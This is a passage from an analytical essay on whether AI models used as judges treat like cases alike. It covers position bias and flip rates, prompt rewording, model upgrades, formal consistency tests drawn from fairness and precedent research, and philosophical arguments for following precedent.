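A position-bias score near zero can also mislead, because a judge that favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can have little bias on average. GPT-5.4-mini's score was only 0.013, but it changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a plain rerun, since its repeat reliability was 0.889. For the person whose case is affected, how often verdicts change matters more than the average bias.

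It is also easier to interpret. Qwen's flip rate on MT-Bench was 18.9%. If every comparison had a winner, flips at that rate could move the first answer's win rate at most 9.5 points from 50%, but the reported bias is twice that. Ties may be affecting this figure as well.

| Judge | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate after swap, MT-Bench | Flip rate after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
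| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Average of 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Most judges became more sensitive to order on the harder benchmark, but the two strongest did not. Judges have become more consistent since the earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, which found flip rates of 25% to 50%. The researchers suppressed step-by-step reasoning in the models that normally use it, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

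Order still matters on hard legal questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of leading models on questions from real cases and found all of them unstable when the order of the parties or their arguments changed. A court or company can't avoid this, because one side's argument has to come first. A company could put the customer first in every dispute, which would at least treat all customers the same, but any position bias would then favour the same side every time.

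Some cases seem to produce unstable verdicts whichever model judges them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave five AI judges from 2026 a position test, among others. When one judge's verdict flipped on a prompt, another judge's verdict on the same prompt also flipped 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first verdict held. There was much less overlap on the 500 legal questions, where the correlation between any two models' stability was below 0.2, so most of the instability was specific to each model. The results may differ because the models tested on the legal questions were older and only chance varied between runs.

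### Rewording the question

Yagubyan also wrote two versions of the judge's instructions that meant the same thing. One told the model it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair evaluator and gave it steps to follow. Across ten tasks and two models, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. Some of those majorities might have changed even with identical instructions, because 20 runs are too few to reliably identify the majority when verdicts are closely split.

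When US judges interpret contracts and statutes, they often ask what a word means to ordinary speakers of English, and some have suggested asking a language model. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how wording affects models' answers to legal questions. It gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios with nine wordings of the same question. The simplest asked whether the policy covered the customer, "yes or no". Others reversed this to "no or yes", asked whether the customer was *not* covered, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or listed two options.

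At least one wording produced a different answer from the others in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Adding "not" to the statement that one 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to agree with shifted its share of "covered" verdicts by about 45 percentage points.

These results are weak evidence about current AI judges. Most of the models were small, some had no training in following instructions, and three gave the same answer to every scenario under the simplest wording. Some of the questions would confuse people too, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered. GPT-4, whose answers best matched those of humans, gave the same answer to all nine wordings on only 5 scenarios, but to seven or eight of them on another 120. Confusing questions don't explain all of the inconsistency, though, because even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were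 unanimous only a third of the time.

Purushothama and colleagues worry about "prompt shopping", in which a lawyer rewords the question until the model gives an answer that favors the client. A refund desk can prevent that by using one prompt for everybody. Amira and Ben would then face the same question, but their refunds could depend on a phrase that a developer chose without much thought. A fixed prompt also doesn't remove differences between the customers' own messages.

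### Replacing the judge

A model's owner can replace it at any time, so customers who complain a day apart may be judged by different models. For example, in 2024 a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and reported that both suggested it might, though their answers didn't decide the case. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published the decision.

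In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked newer models the trampoline question ten times each in March 2025. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned toward yes twice. Gemini 1.5 leaned toward no all ten times. Each model was consistent across its own runs, but the two disagreed, so rerunning either one alone would have given the judge false confidence.

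Upgrades don't reliably make judges more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited two upgrade paths on four sets of human-labelled answers. One path covered four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the other covered four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size brought a clear improvement, and only on two of the four sets, in one of which accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a statistically significant difference, and the newest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

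Two AI judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, they could disagree on as many as 40% of them if they never made the same mistake. An upgrade that leaves the accuracy score unchanged could therefore reverse the outcome for many people. To find out whether it does, a company has to run both models on the same cases and count the verdicts that differ.

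Estimates of how often AI judges disagree with each other vary. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 tasks (kappa = 0.51), although both came from OpenAI. Pairs of 2026 judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* agreed on 90% of verdicts. Yagubyan's study used only closely matched answers, which probably explains much of the gap.

A newer model can also show a bias that an older one did not. *Judge AI* (2026) reran a simulated court case on several newer models. In the original experiment, sympathy for a party did not affect the AI judge's decisions, even when the researchers tried to make it matter. Sympathy did affect several of the newer models, though not uniformly. The paper suggests this is because the newer models could take in the full case materials and so pick up on subtler cues.

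### Do AI judges disagree where human experts do?

If AI judges disagree on the same cases as human experts, their disagreement could show which cases are close calls. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested this on the 15 Thai bar-exam answers. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI judges each scored the answers independently, using the same question, model answer and official grading rules.

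The three examiners had an alpha of 0.36, while a panel of three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) had an alpha of 0.77. Nearly all of the difference came from three answers to a question about company law. Without them, the examiners' alpha rose to 0.73, close to the AI panel's 0.79.

In all three answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion without citing the code section that decides the matter. The grading rules allow up to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 points if the reasoning is good. They don't specify which applies when the key citation is missing. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave scores of 1, 1 and 2. The other two gave scores between 6 and 8.

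The AI judges did not split in the same way. On these three answers, 22 of the 26 judges averaged at least 5 points, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner's marks, and its scores were erratic (0.5, 1 and 5.5). The pattern held across companies and model sizes.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that AI judges converge on the majority reading and miss a legitimate minority one. That may be right, but three examiners are too few to tell whether a third of Thai examiners would be this strict or hardly any would. The sample is also so small that the gap in alpha between the two panels could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.76.

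Even so, the results suggest that agreement among AI judges is not a reliable sign that a case is clear. Suppose an exam board used the three-model panel and sent an answer to a human whenever the models' scores were far apart. The board would be most likely to send the answer that the models scored 4, 6 and 7, although the examiners had nearly agreed on it, with scores of 6, 6 and 7. It would probably miss the answer that split the examiners most, with scores of 1, 7 and 8, because the models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6.

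## How can one test whether different but similar cases are treated alike?

Repeat consistency is easy to test, because the same case should always get the same verdict. Testing similar cases is harder, because they always differ in something, even if only the customer's name. Opposite verdicts on Amira and Ben are evidence of inconsistency only once someone has decided that the differences between their cases don't matter. Philosophers disagree about what makes cases alike, but a tester has to take some view. There are four kinds of test, each of which needs a different input: a list of irrelevant facts, a measure of the distance between cases, an assumption that the items have a single ranking, or a list of factors that favour each side.

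### Changing one fact

The most direct method is to take a real case, change one fact and compare the verdicts. The verdict should stay the same if the fact is irrelevant, such as the colour of Ben's kettle, and change if the fact is decisive. For example, Ben should lose if his hinge snapped on day 45 instead of day 12, because the policy covers only 30 days. A tester needs both kinds of edit, because a desk that refuses everybody would pass all the tests that change only irrelevant facts.

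Swapping the order of two answers is a test of this type, although it changes only how the case is presented. *Judge AI* changed the case itself by varying how sympathetic a party was in a simulated court case.

As with order swaps, some verdicts would have changed on a plain rerun, so the tester has to compare the rate of changes with the rate on plain reruns. The direction of the changes also helps, because noise should change about as many verdicts in each direction, while a bias against blue kettles would mostly turn approvals into refusals.

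Edited pairs work best on close calls. Suppose a blue kettle lowers a customer's chance of approval from 50% to 38%. If the judge behaves like a standard logistic model, the same bias would lower a 99% chance only to 98.4%, a drop that would take thousands of runs to detect. A desk could pass this test on easy requests and still treat people unequally whenever the policy leaves room for judgment.

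The tester also has to be right about which facts are irrelevant. The policy treats day two and day twelve the same, but a hinge that snaps on day two may be better evidence of a manufacturing fault, so a judge that decides the two claims differently might be reading them sensibly. Even if the tester correctly identifies the irrelevant facts, the test covers only the differences that someone thought to try, usually one at a time. Real customers differ in many ways at once, and twenty irrelevant yes-or-no details can combine in more than a million ways.

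### Requiring similar chances for similar cases

Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general condition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), known as individual fairness. It applies to every pair of cases x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the judge gives to each possible verdict on x, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how much the two cases differ for the purpose of the decision. For a yes-or-no verdict, the condition reduces to |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y), where p is the chance of approval. If Amira's and Ben's requests are 0.05 apart and Amira's has a 90% chance of approval, Ben's chance must be between 85% and 95%. An edit to an irrelevant fact is the special case where d is zero.

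The condition limits differences in people's chances but not in their verdicts. A desk that decides every request by coin toss satisfies it perfectly, even if identical requests often get opposite answers. So does a desk that refuses everybody. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the condition as a constraint on a system otherwise designed to decide well, and anyone using it as a test would have to check repeat consistency and accuracy separately.

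It also fits badly with deadlines. A judge with no noise grants each case with probability 0 or 1, so any case it grants must be at a distance of at least 1 from any case it refuses. If each extra day adds 0.1 to the distance, the chance of a refund can fall by at most ten percentage points a day. The desk would then have to pay some customers whose kettles broke after day 30, or refuse some whose kettles broke before it. The shop can avoid this by defining day 30 and day 31 as far apart, but then the distance just restates the policy.

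Choosing d is the main difficulty. Dwork and colleagues assume that someone will supply it, perhaps a regulator, and argue that it should be public and open to revision. Software that compares the wording of two messages is a poor guide to how similar the claims are. Carla's message could match Amira's almost word for word, apart from a clause about having glued the hinge. Ben might describe exactly what happened to Amira in a long complaint that shares hardly a phrase with hers. Learning d from the desk's past verdicts would be circular, because the test is meant to check whether those verdicts were consistent.

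### Checking verdicts against each other

If the answers have a true ranking, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must be wrong at least once. The tester can detect this without knowing the ranking. Feng, Wang and colleagues used this idea to test thirteen models without human labels in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

The study used 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could call a tie, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were close in quality.

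Two measures summarise the results. The first is the share of unstable pairs, meaning those where the judge's preference changed when the order was swapped. This includes pairs where the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy set | Unstable pairs, hard set | Changes needed per question, easy set | Changes needed per question, hard set |
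|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Graduate-level students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both fail in "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases. The detailed results match that figure for Gemini but are much worse for GPT-5-Chat. Newer models may well do better than either.

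The second measure mostly repeats the result of the order swap, because most of the changes in the last column come from unstable pairs rather than cycles. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so Gemini's 25% of 15 pairs accounts for 3.75 of its 4.1 changes. The remaining 0.35 equals about one clear three-way cycle in every six questions, since removing such a cycle means reversing one pair's verdict in both orders, which counts as two changes. More cycles may be hidden among the unstable pairs, because the calculation keeps whichever of two conflicting verdicts fits the ranking better.

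Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so that nobody could rely on memory. The human figures therefore include disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared only with itself. This means the students' results don't show that Gemini is more consistent than a person.

Feng and colleagues suggest that one reason a judge might contradict itself is that it changes its criteria from one comparison to the next. When they had a model write one scoring guide per question and use it for all 15 pairs, unstable pairs fell by 16% and the changes needed fell by 11%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain some of the problem, but most of it remained.

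Fixed criteria can produce cycles as well. Suppose a judge prefers whichever essay is better on at least two of three criteria, and ranks three essays like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Style | B | C | A |
| Structure | C | A | B |

A judge who always prefers whichever option is better on more criteria can still have circular preferences. This happens if A beats B on accuracy and structure, B beats C on accuracy and style, and C beats A on style and structure. Ties raise a similar problem. A teacher who treats essays within three marks of each other as equal will tie a 70 with a 72 and a 72 with a 74, but prefer the 74 to the 70. That is incoherent by the second measure, although the teacher has done nothing unreasonable.

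A judge can also contradict its own scores. Feng and colleagues had the models score each answer separately and checked how often the scores agreed with the same model's direct comparison of the answers. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed 78% of the time on the easy set and 42% on the hard set, the best result on both. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable judge in direct comparisons, agreed 69% and 33% of the time. Ties probably explain part of this, because two similar answers can both get 8 out of 10 even if the judge slightly prefers one. A stricter test would count a pair as a contradiction only when the answer with the higher score loses the direct comparison.

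The main weakness of these checks is that they can't detect a coherent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, so it would get a perfect result on both measures. Feng and colleagues are right that a judge's incoherence sets a minimum on its errors, but it doesn't set a maximum. They also found that more coherent judges made fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so a correlation across thirteen models of very different strength is weak grounds for trusting a particular judge because it is coherent.

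A refund desk that only approves or refuses claims produces no rankings to check. To use this method, the shop would need to have the model score the claims or choose the stronger of two.

### Comparing a new case with past decisions

Researchers in AI and law have developed a test for plain verdicts that treats each past decision as a precedent and identifies which later decisions would contradict it. The philosopher John Horty set out two versions in 2011, the result model and the reason model. Both describe a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other.

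Suppose the refund desk recognises four factors. Two favour the customer: the part broke in ordinary use (p1), and the customer sent a photo of the break (p2). Two favour the shop: the customer has no receipt (d1), and the customer had already repaired the part (d2). In this version, Amira sent a photo but had lost her receipt, and the desk paid her because the hinge broke in ordinary use.

| Claim | Factors | Result model | Reason model |
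|---|---|---|---|
| Amira (already decided) | p1, p2, d1 | Granted | Granted because of p1 |
| Ben | p1, d1 | The desk may decide either way | The desk must grant the claim |
| Carla | p1, d1, d2 | The desk may decide either way | The desk may refuse, if it relies on d2 |

Under the result model, a precedent controls only cases that are at least as strong for the winner. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner and no extra factor against. A customer with a photo and a receipt would have to win, because that claim is stronger than Amira's. Ben has no photo, so his claim is weaker than hers. The desk can refuse it without contradicting its earlier decision, since Amira may have won because of her photo.

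The reason model also uses the desk's stated reason. The desk paid Amira because of p1, which ranked p1 above d1, the only factor against her. d1 is also the only factor against Ben, so refusing him would contradict that ranking, and he must win. Carla's claim includes d2, which the desk did not weigh in Amira's case, so it may distinguish Carla's. It still can't refuse her merely for having no receipt, because it has already decided that a missing receipt doesn't outweigh a break in ordinary use.

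The reason model is stricter, but it depends on the stated reason, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that played no part in its verdict. If the photo actually persuaded the desk to pay Amira, the desk would still be bound by its written explanation under the reason model. That may be fair to Ben, who can read the explanation and rely on it. Someone auditing thousands of old verdicts with no reasons attached can use only the result model.

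The formal rules of distinguishing allow the desk to use the blue kettle to distinguish Ben's case from Amira's. Both models prevent this because colour isn't on the list of factors. However, this depends entirely on the list, which somebody has to write. The models also assume that each factor always favours the same side, which isn't always true. In an example from Prakken and Sartor, rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they might be a reason to go.

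### Counting conflicts in a body of decisions

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, turned the result model into a measure for whole datasets. Their version can handle quantities as well as yes-or-no factors. If a judge rates a 30-year-old with five previous offences as a high risk, a 24-year-old with ten must also be a high risk, on the assumption that youth and previous offences both point towards reoffending. The measure is the percentage of cases that no other case contradicts:

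consistency = 100 × (1 − contradicted cases / all cases)

Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the measure to records of 5,873 people in Florida whom COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, had assessed, and found consistency of 8.1%. The records show whether each person went on to reoffend, so the low figure doesn't mean that a judge or a program was inconsistent. As the researchers point out, people don't follow precedent when they commit crimes. When the researchers cut the records down to age and previous offences, and relabelled them using a simple rule for predicting reoffending, consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%.

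The COMPAS records also show how sensitive the measure is to outliers. A 23-year-old man with eleven previous offences did not reoffend, so his case conflicted with those of 1,765 people who looked like lower risks but did reoffend. A 49-year-old woman with no previous offences did reoffend, and her case conflicted with another 2,296. Suppose, similarly, that a refund desk decides 100 claims and its only mistake is to refuse one that is stronger than all 60 it granted. Those 61 claims are all now in conflict, so consistency is 39%, but correcting one verdict would raise it to 100%. The percentage counts every case involved in a conflict. Counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change, as Feng and colleagues do for rankings, gives a better idea of how many mistakes there were.

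Decisions that follow a rule perfectly can also score badly. One dataset in the study contains 99,988 invented applications for a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. A formula decided every application without error, but consistency was only 48.5%. The formula required in-patients' hospitals to be nearby and out-patients' hospitals to be far away, so greater distance helped some applications and hurt others. The software still had to treat greater distance as always helping or always hurting. A different statistical method happened to pick the opposite direction, and consistency rose to 71.1%. It reached 100% after van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and applied a simpler formula to the rest.

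The same group tested the program's own outputs in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024), using 11,671 assessments. Past cases set upper and lower limits on a new case's score. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one previous offence scores 5 out of 10, and a 20-year-old man with four previous offences scores 8. A 25-year-old woman with two previous offences should then score between 5 and 8.

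By this standard, the risk scores were between 0% and 7% consistent when the researchers themselves decided whether each factor should raise or lower the score. They attribute this mainly to missing information, since COMPAS also uses facts, such as drug problems and work history, that the public dataset leaves out. If the 25-year-old scores 4, she appears to break the pattern, but the older woman may have a worse drug problem. An auditor who sees fewer facts than the judge did will find conflicts that don't exist.

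The program's recommended level of supervision was a fairer test, because its main inputs, the risk scores, are in the dataset. Consistency was 84% using the raw risk scores, 100% using scores converted to a scale of one to ten, and 72% using the labels low, medium and high. The analysis also exposed an error in how the published data converted raw scores to the ten-point scale, which had apparently gone unnoticed through years of scrutiny. Finding such errors is a practical use for the method, even if the percentage itself is hard to interpret. But when van Woerkom and colleagues let a regression choose the direction in which each input should push the recommendation, consistency fell from 100% to 22% for the ten-point scores and from 72% to 0% for the labels. The recommendations were the same in both analyses, so the drop came entirely from changing the assumed directions.

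Real court decisions contain conflicts as well. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (*The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*) studied 201 US court opinions on whether the police had enough grounds to detain a driver at the roadside on suspicion of carrying drugs. They repeatedly held back a fifth of the cases and looked for precedents among the rest. About 86% of the held-back cases had at least one applicable precedent, but only 69% had applicable precedents that all agreed. This implies that about one case in six had precedents on both sides.

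Some of these conflicts may come from the factor list. The police won some cases where the only factor in their favour was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, and lost others where they had that factor and more. Courts tended to accept strong signs, such as a strong smell of marijuana, and to reject weaker ones, such as syringes. A list that records only whether a sign was present makes those decisions look more contradictory than they are. A more detailed list would remove some conflicts, but if it is so detailed that every case has its own factor, no precedent ever applies and any set of verdicts counts as consistent.

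### When past decisions already conflict

The original reason model permits a decision only if it leaves the whole body of cases consistent. If two old cases already contradict each other, the model permits no decision at all. Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* examines a change Horty had suggested, which requires only that a new decision not add any conflicts.

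Her main example concerns people who moved abroad and want to stop paying income tax at home. Mr A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only one month there, and the court ruled for his home country because of the short stay. Mrs B's situation was the same except that she had also opened a bank account abroad, and she won because of her job. The two rulings conflict, since one ranks the short stay above the job and the other does the reverse.

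Mr C now applies. He has a permanent job abroad and has stayed there one month, but he owns a house at home. His job is the only factor in his favour, and the court decided in Mr A's case that a job doesn't outweigh a short stay. Mrs B had a stronger claim because she had no house at home, so her case doesn't help him. The court must rule for the home country, even though its precedents conflict.

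Under this rule, a decision is forbidden only if some precedent defeats it and none supports it. Canavotto proves that the rule always permits at least one verdict, so a court never faces contradictory orders. If both sides have support, she suggests preferring the decision with fewer precedents against it and at least as many in favour. The check is practical for a large record because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of past cases rather than exponentially with the number of factors.

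*When Precedents Clash* (2024) instead settles conflicts between precedents by the rank of the courts and the order of their decisions, although an AI judge with no court above it could use only the order. Morello and colleagues give more weight to precedents that have proved reliable guides to other cases, but their method predicted the roadside cases barely better than counting the precedents on each side.

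The rule against new conflicts has a serious gap for an AI judge. Suppose the desk has paid Amira and refused Ben on identical factors because its verdicts are noisy. When a third customer makes the same claim, either verdict follows a precedent and so adds no new conflict. The desk could go on paying some customers and refusing others for years without breaking the rule. Following the majority of precedents would stop this, but the first two are split, so chance could again decide the third verdict. That verdict would then settle every later identical claim.

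## Why should like cases be treated alike?

The tests above all count different verdicts on similar cases as a fault. Most people would agree, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. If the policy entitles Ben to a refund, he should get one whatever happened to Amira, and if it doesn't, it isn't obvious why her good luck should help him.

Peters, in *Foolish Consistency* (1996), distinguishes valuing consistency for its effects, such as letting people plan, from valuing it for its own sake. The US Supreme Court has relied on both justifications, in opinions that Justice David Souter wrote or co-wrote. Its main opinion in a 1991 tax case based precedent on the principle that similar litigants should get the same treatment. In a 1992 abortion case, it treated precedent as a practical policy with advantages and disadvantages.

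There are six main arguments for following past decisions. Two of them, equal treatment and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of integrity, are reasons to value consistency for its own sake.

| Argument | Premises | Does it need people who plan around decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | People in the same position deserve the same treatment. This person is in the same position as an earlier one. | No |
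| Predictability and reliance | People can arrange their affairs better if they can foresee verdicts. They can foresee them better if judges follow past ones. | Yes |
| Earlier judges' knowledge | Earlier judges had the skill and time to get the answer right. The present judge could be mistaken. | No |
| Saved effort | Working out an answer takes time. Reusing an old answer takes less. | No |
| Restraint on power | Judges with a free hand can favour whomever they like. A duty to follow past decisions makes that harder. | No |
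| Integrity | A government should apply one coherent set of principles to everyone. Its past decisions help to show what those principles are. | No |

### Consistency for its effects

The common argument that judges should follow past decisions because the public expects it is circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A firm that orders stationery in January may lead its supplier to hope for another order, but the supplier has no right to one. Likewise, Ben is entitled to rely on Amira's refund only if the desk already has a practice of following its decisions, or some other good reason to follow them, so his expectation can't be the reason for starting the practice.

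A better version of the argument starts from what the encyclopedia calls replicability. If judges give weight to past decisions, an outsider who knows those decisions can make an informed guess about the next one and so avoid breaking the law. This is a reason to start following precedent, including some bad decisions, because people can plan around a mistake they can foresee. But the argument is weak where decisions are secret, or where knowing about them wouldn't change how anyone acts.

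The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on anyone making plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explain that an appeal court may have more judges, more experienced judges and more time. That is a good reason for a lower court to defer to it. It doesn't explain why a court should follow its own past decisions, since courts don't generally get worse at law over time.

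Saving effort is a reason not to reopen a question, but it gives a judge little reason to keep an old answer after reexamining it and concluding that it was wrong, because most of the work is already done. Following precedent may not even save effort overall, since finding and distinguishing precedents also takes work. Richard Posner, a judge whom Peters cites, called it "plausible although not certain" that precedent reduces judges' workload.

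To restrain judges' power, precedent must bind them even in cases that are not quite the same. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that exactly the same question seldom comes back to the same court, so precedent matters mainly when it makes judges ignore relevant differences. Otherwise a judge could nearly always find a reason not to follow it. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, gives the example of a cruel parent who rewards one daughter for cleaning her room and punishes the other for the same thing, claiming that the cases differ because one of the girls has a missing tooth. But restraint can conflict with equal treatment, because a rule strict enough to prevent such excuses will sometimes treat unlike cases alike, which was also the complaint about sentencing guidelines.

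### Does equality add anything?

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen argued that "treat like cases alike" has no content of its own. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. No two people are alike in every way, and any two people are alike in some way. The principle therefore applies to nobody or to everybody unless "alike" means alike in the ways that matter.
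2. Only a rule about what people are owed can tell us which ways matter.
3. Once we have that rule, we can apply it to each person separately. Comparing them adds nothing.

Suppose a state licenses anyone who passes the bar exam to practise law. Two people who pass should both get licences, but each should get one because they passed, not because the other got one. Similarly, if the shop's policy covers snapped hinges, the shop owes Ben a refund even if Amira never existed. Westen thought that talk of equality also causes confusion, and that lawyers should give it up.

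One reply is that some injustices consist of unequal treatment. Erwin Chemerinsky, another law professor, gives the example of a nineteenth-century case in which San Francisco refused laundry permits to every Chinese applicant and granted them to 79 of 80 white applicants. Peters answers that the city wronged the Chinese applicants by refusing them because of their race, which was irrelevant to whether they should get permits. I think Peters is right about what made the refusals wrong, but nobody could have shown the city's reason so clearly without comparing the two groups. So comparison is useful evidence of injustice even if Westen is right.

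Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982) attacks the third step. The US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but the word "speech" doesn't settle whether this protects someone who hangs the state governor in effigy. A court has to ask whether the act is more like criticising the governor in public, which the Constitution protects, or more like hanging the governor, which it does not. Judges therefore have to compare cases to find out what the rule requires, so if equality is empty, rules are too. Burton concludes that a method that would get rid of both must be flawed. This is a good reason to keep comparing cases, but not to stick with a comparison that now looks mistaken.

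In *The Substance of Equality*, Waldron (1991) grants that many complaints about inequality are about something else. For example, Black demonstrators whose marches the police keep breaking up would not be satisfied if the police broke up white people's marches too. But Waldron argues that choosing rules often requires a deeper idea of equality, that every person has equal worth. A law that gives graduates two votes can be objectionable on that ground even if it treats all graduates alike. His argument supports using equality to choose rules, but it doesn't settle how much a past verdict should count.

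The most useful reply for judges is that past decisions matter in close calls. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone innocently buys stolen goods and the original owner wants them back. Some legal systems side with the buyer and others with the owner, and arguably neither answer is better. Westen's third step fails here because there is no single correct answer to what each person is owed. Once a court has sided with the owner, fairness to later owners is a reason to side with them too. If a snapped hinge is a close call, Amira's refund gives Ben a claim to one that he would not otherwise have.

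### Repeating a wrong decision

Equality is harder to defend when the earlier decision was clearly wrong. In Peters's restatement, which at least gives the principle content, the bare fact that one person got a certain treatment is a reason to give it to anyone in the same position. In his example, X fails the bar exam but gets a licence through a clerical error. Y then gets the same failing score. The restated principle gives Y some claim to a licence, whereas the ordinary principle gives Y none because the rule requires refusing both of them.

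Peters rejects the restated principle for several reasons:

- **It conflicts with itself.** Giving Y a licence treats Y like X, but unlike everyone else who failed and was correctly refused.
- **It depends on luck.** If Y's application had come first, the same refusal would have been entirely proper.
- **It passes on bad reasons.** Suppose a judge wrongly lets a woman's lawsuit proceed because he finds her attractive. If the next judge copies the result, her looks help to decide a stranger's case.
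- **It isn't needed to explain our unease.** Different verdicts on identical cases show that at least one is unjust, and they may also damage confidence in the courts.

He concludes that courts should follow precedent only when the consequences justify it.

If the first person was wrongly refused, Peters seems clearly right. Suppose the desk had refused Amira by mistake and now refused Ben to match. Ben would lose money he was owed, and Amira would be no better off. Even if equality were only a small reason to refuse him, outweighed here by justice, a reason of that kind would sometimes tip a nearly balanced case towards the wrong result.

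Generous mistakes, such as the one with X's licence, are more tempting to repeat. But Perry (2023) points out in *Precedent and Fairness* that in most civil disputes one side's windfall is the other side's loss. A second undeserved refund would be generous to Ben but unfair to the shop.

The intuition that like cases should be treated alike is still hard to give up. In *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality* (Peters 2000), a parent lets Emily have chocolate cake, regrets it, and then has to decide whether Andy can have some. Giving him cake might prevent a quarrel, so suppose neither child will ever learn what the other got. Peters suspects that many people would still feel some reason to give Andy the cake, although he thinks they would be mistaken.

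Kent Greenawalt, who had criticised Westen in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality* (1983), later replied that people feel wronged when an equal does better, even if they themselves got what they deserved. A parent who gives in to that feeling is responding to a belief in equality for its own sake. This describes well why people care about equality, but it doesn't show that the belief is true.

### Following a decision that may be wrong

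Perry agrees that a known mistake is no reason to make another. He defends precedent on the grounds that a judge only believes the earlier decision was wrong, and could be the one who is mistaken.

He uses a weaker fairness principle: if the first case was decided correctly, it is unfair to decide a like case differently. Let p₁ be the chance that the earlier court was right and p₂ the chance that the present court is. Let C be the value of a correct decision and F the extra value of a fair one. Following the precedent is then better when

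p₁(C + F) > p₂C

If the courts are equally likely to be right, this holds whenever F is above zero. Fairness breaks the tie.

This also answers the objection that fairness is redundant because it only favours decisions that are correct anyway. Suppose one of two closed boxes contains $100, and someone offers you a $50 bonus if you choose the right-hand box and it holds the money. If you could look inside, the bonus wouldn't affect your choice. Since you can't, you should choose the right-hand box.

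Perry's main example is a pair of abortion cases. In 2016 the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law, and in 2020 it heard a challenge to a nearly identical one from Louisiana. By then most of the justices thought the Texas decision was wrong, but the Court followed it. Seven of the eight justices from the Texas case also heard the Louisiana case, and the Court deliberated for seventeen weeks each time. Perry thinks the Court was about equally likely to be right both times.

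The argument works well for real ties, but ties may be rare. The later court can read the earlier court's reasoning and still disagree, whereas the earlier court never heard the later court's objections. That could make the later court slightly more likely to be right. How much more likely it must be to justify departing from precedent depends on the value of fairness relative to correctness. If fairness is worth 2% as much as correctness, a court with a 51% chance of being right should depart from a precedent with a 49% chance. If fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness, a court with a 60% chance of being right should still follow a precedent with a 40% chance. Perry finds it plausible that fairness is worth that much, but admits he has no proper argument for it.

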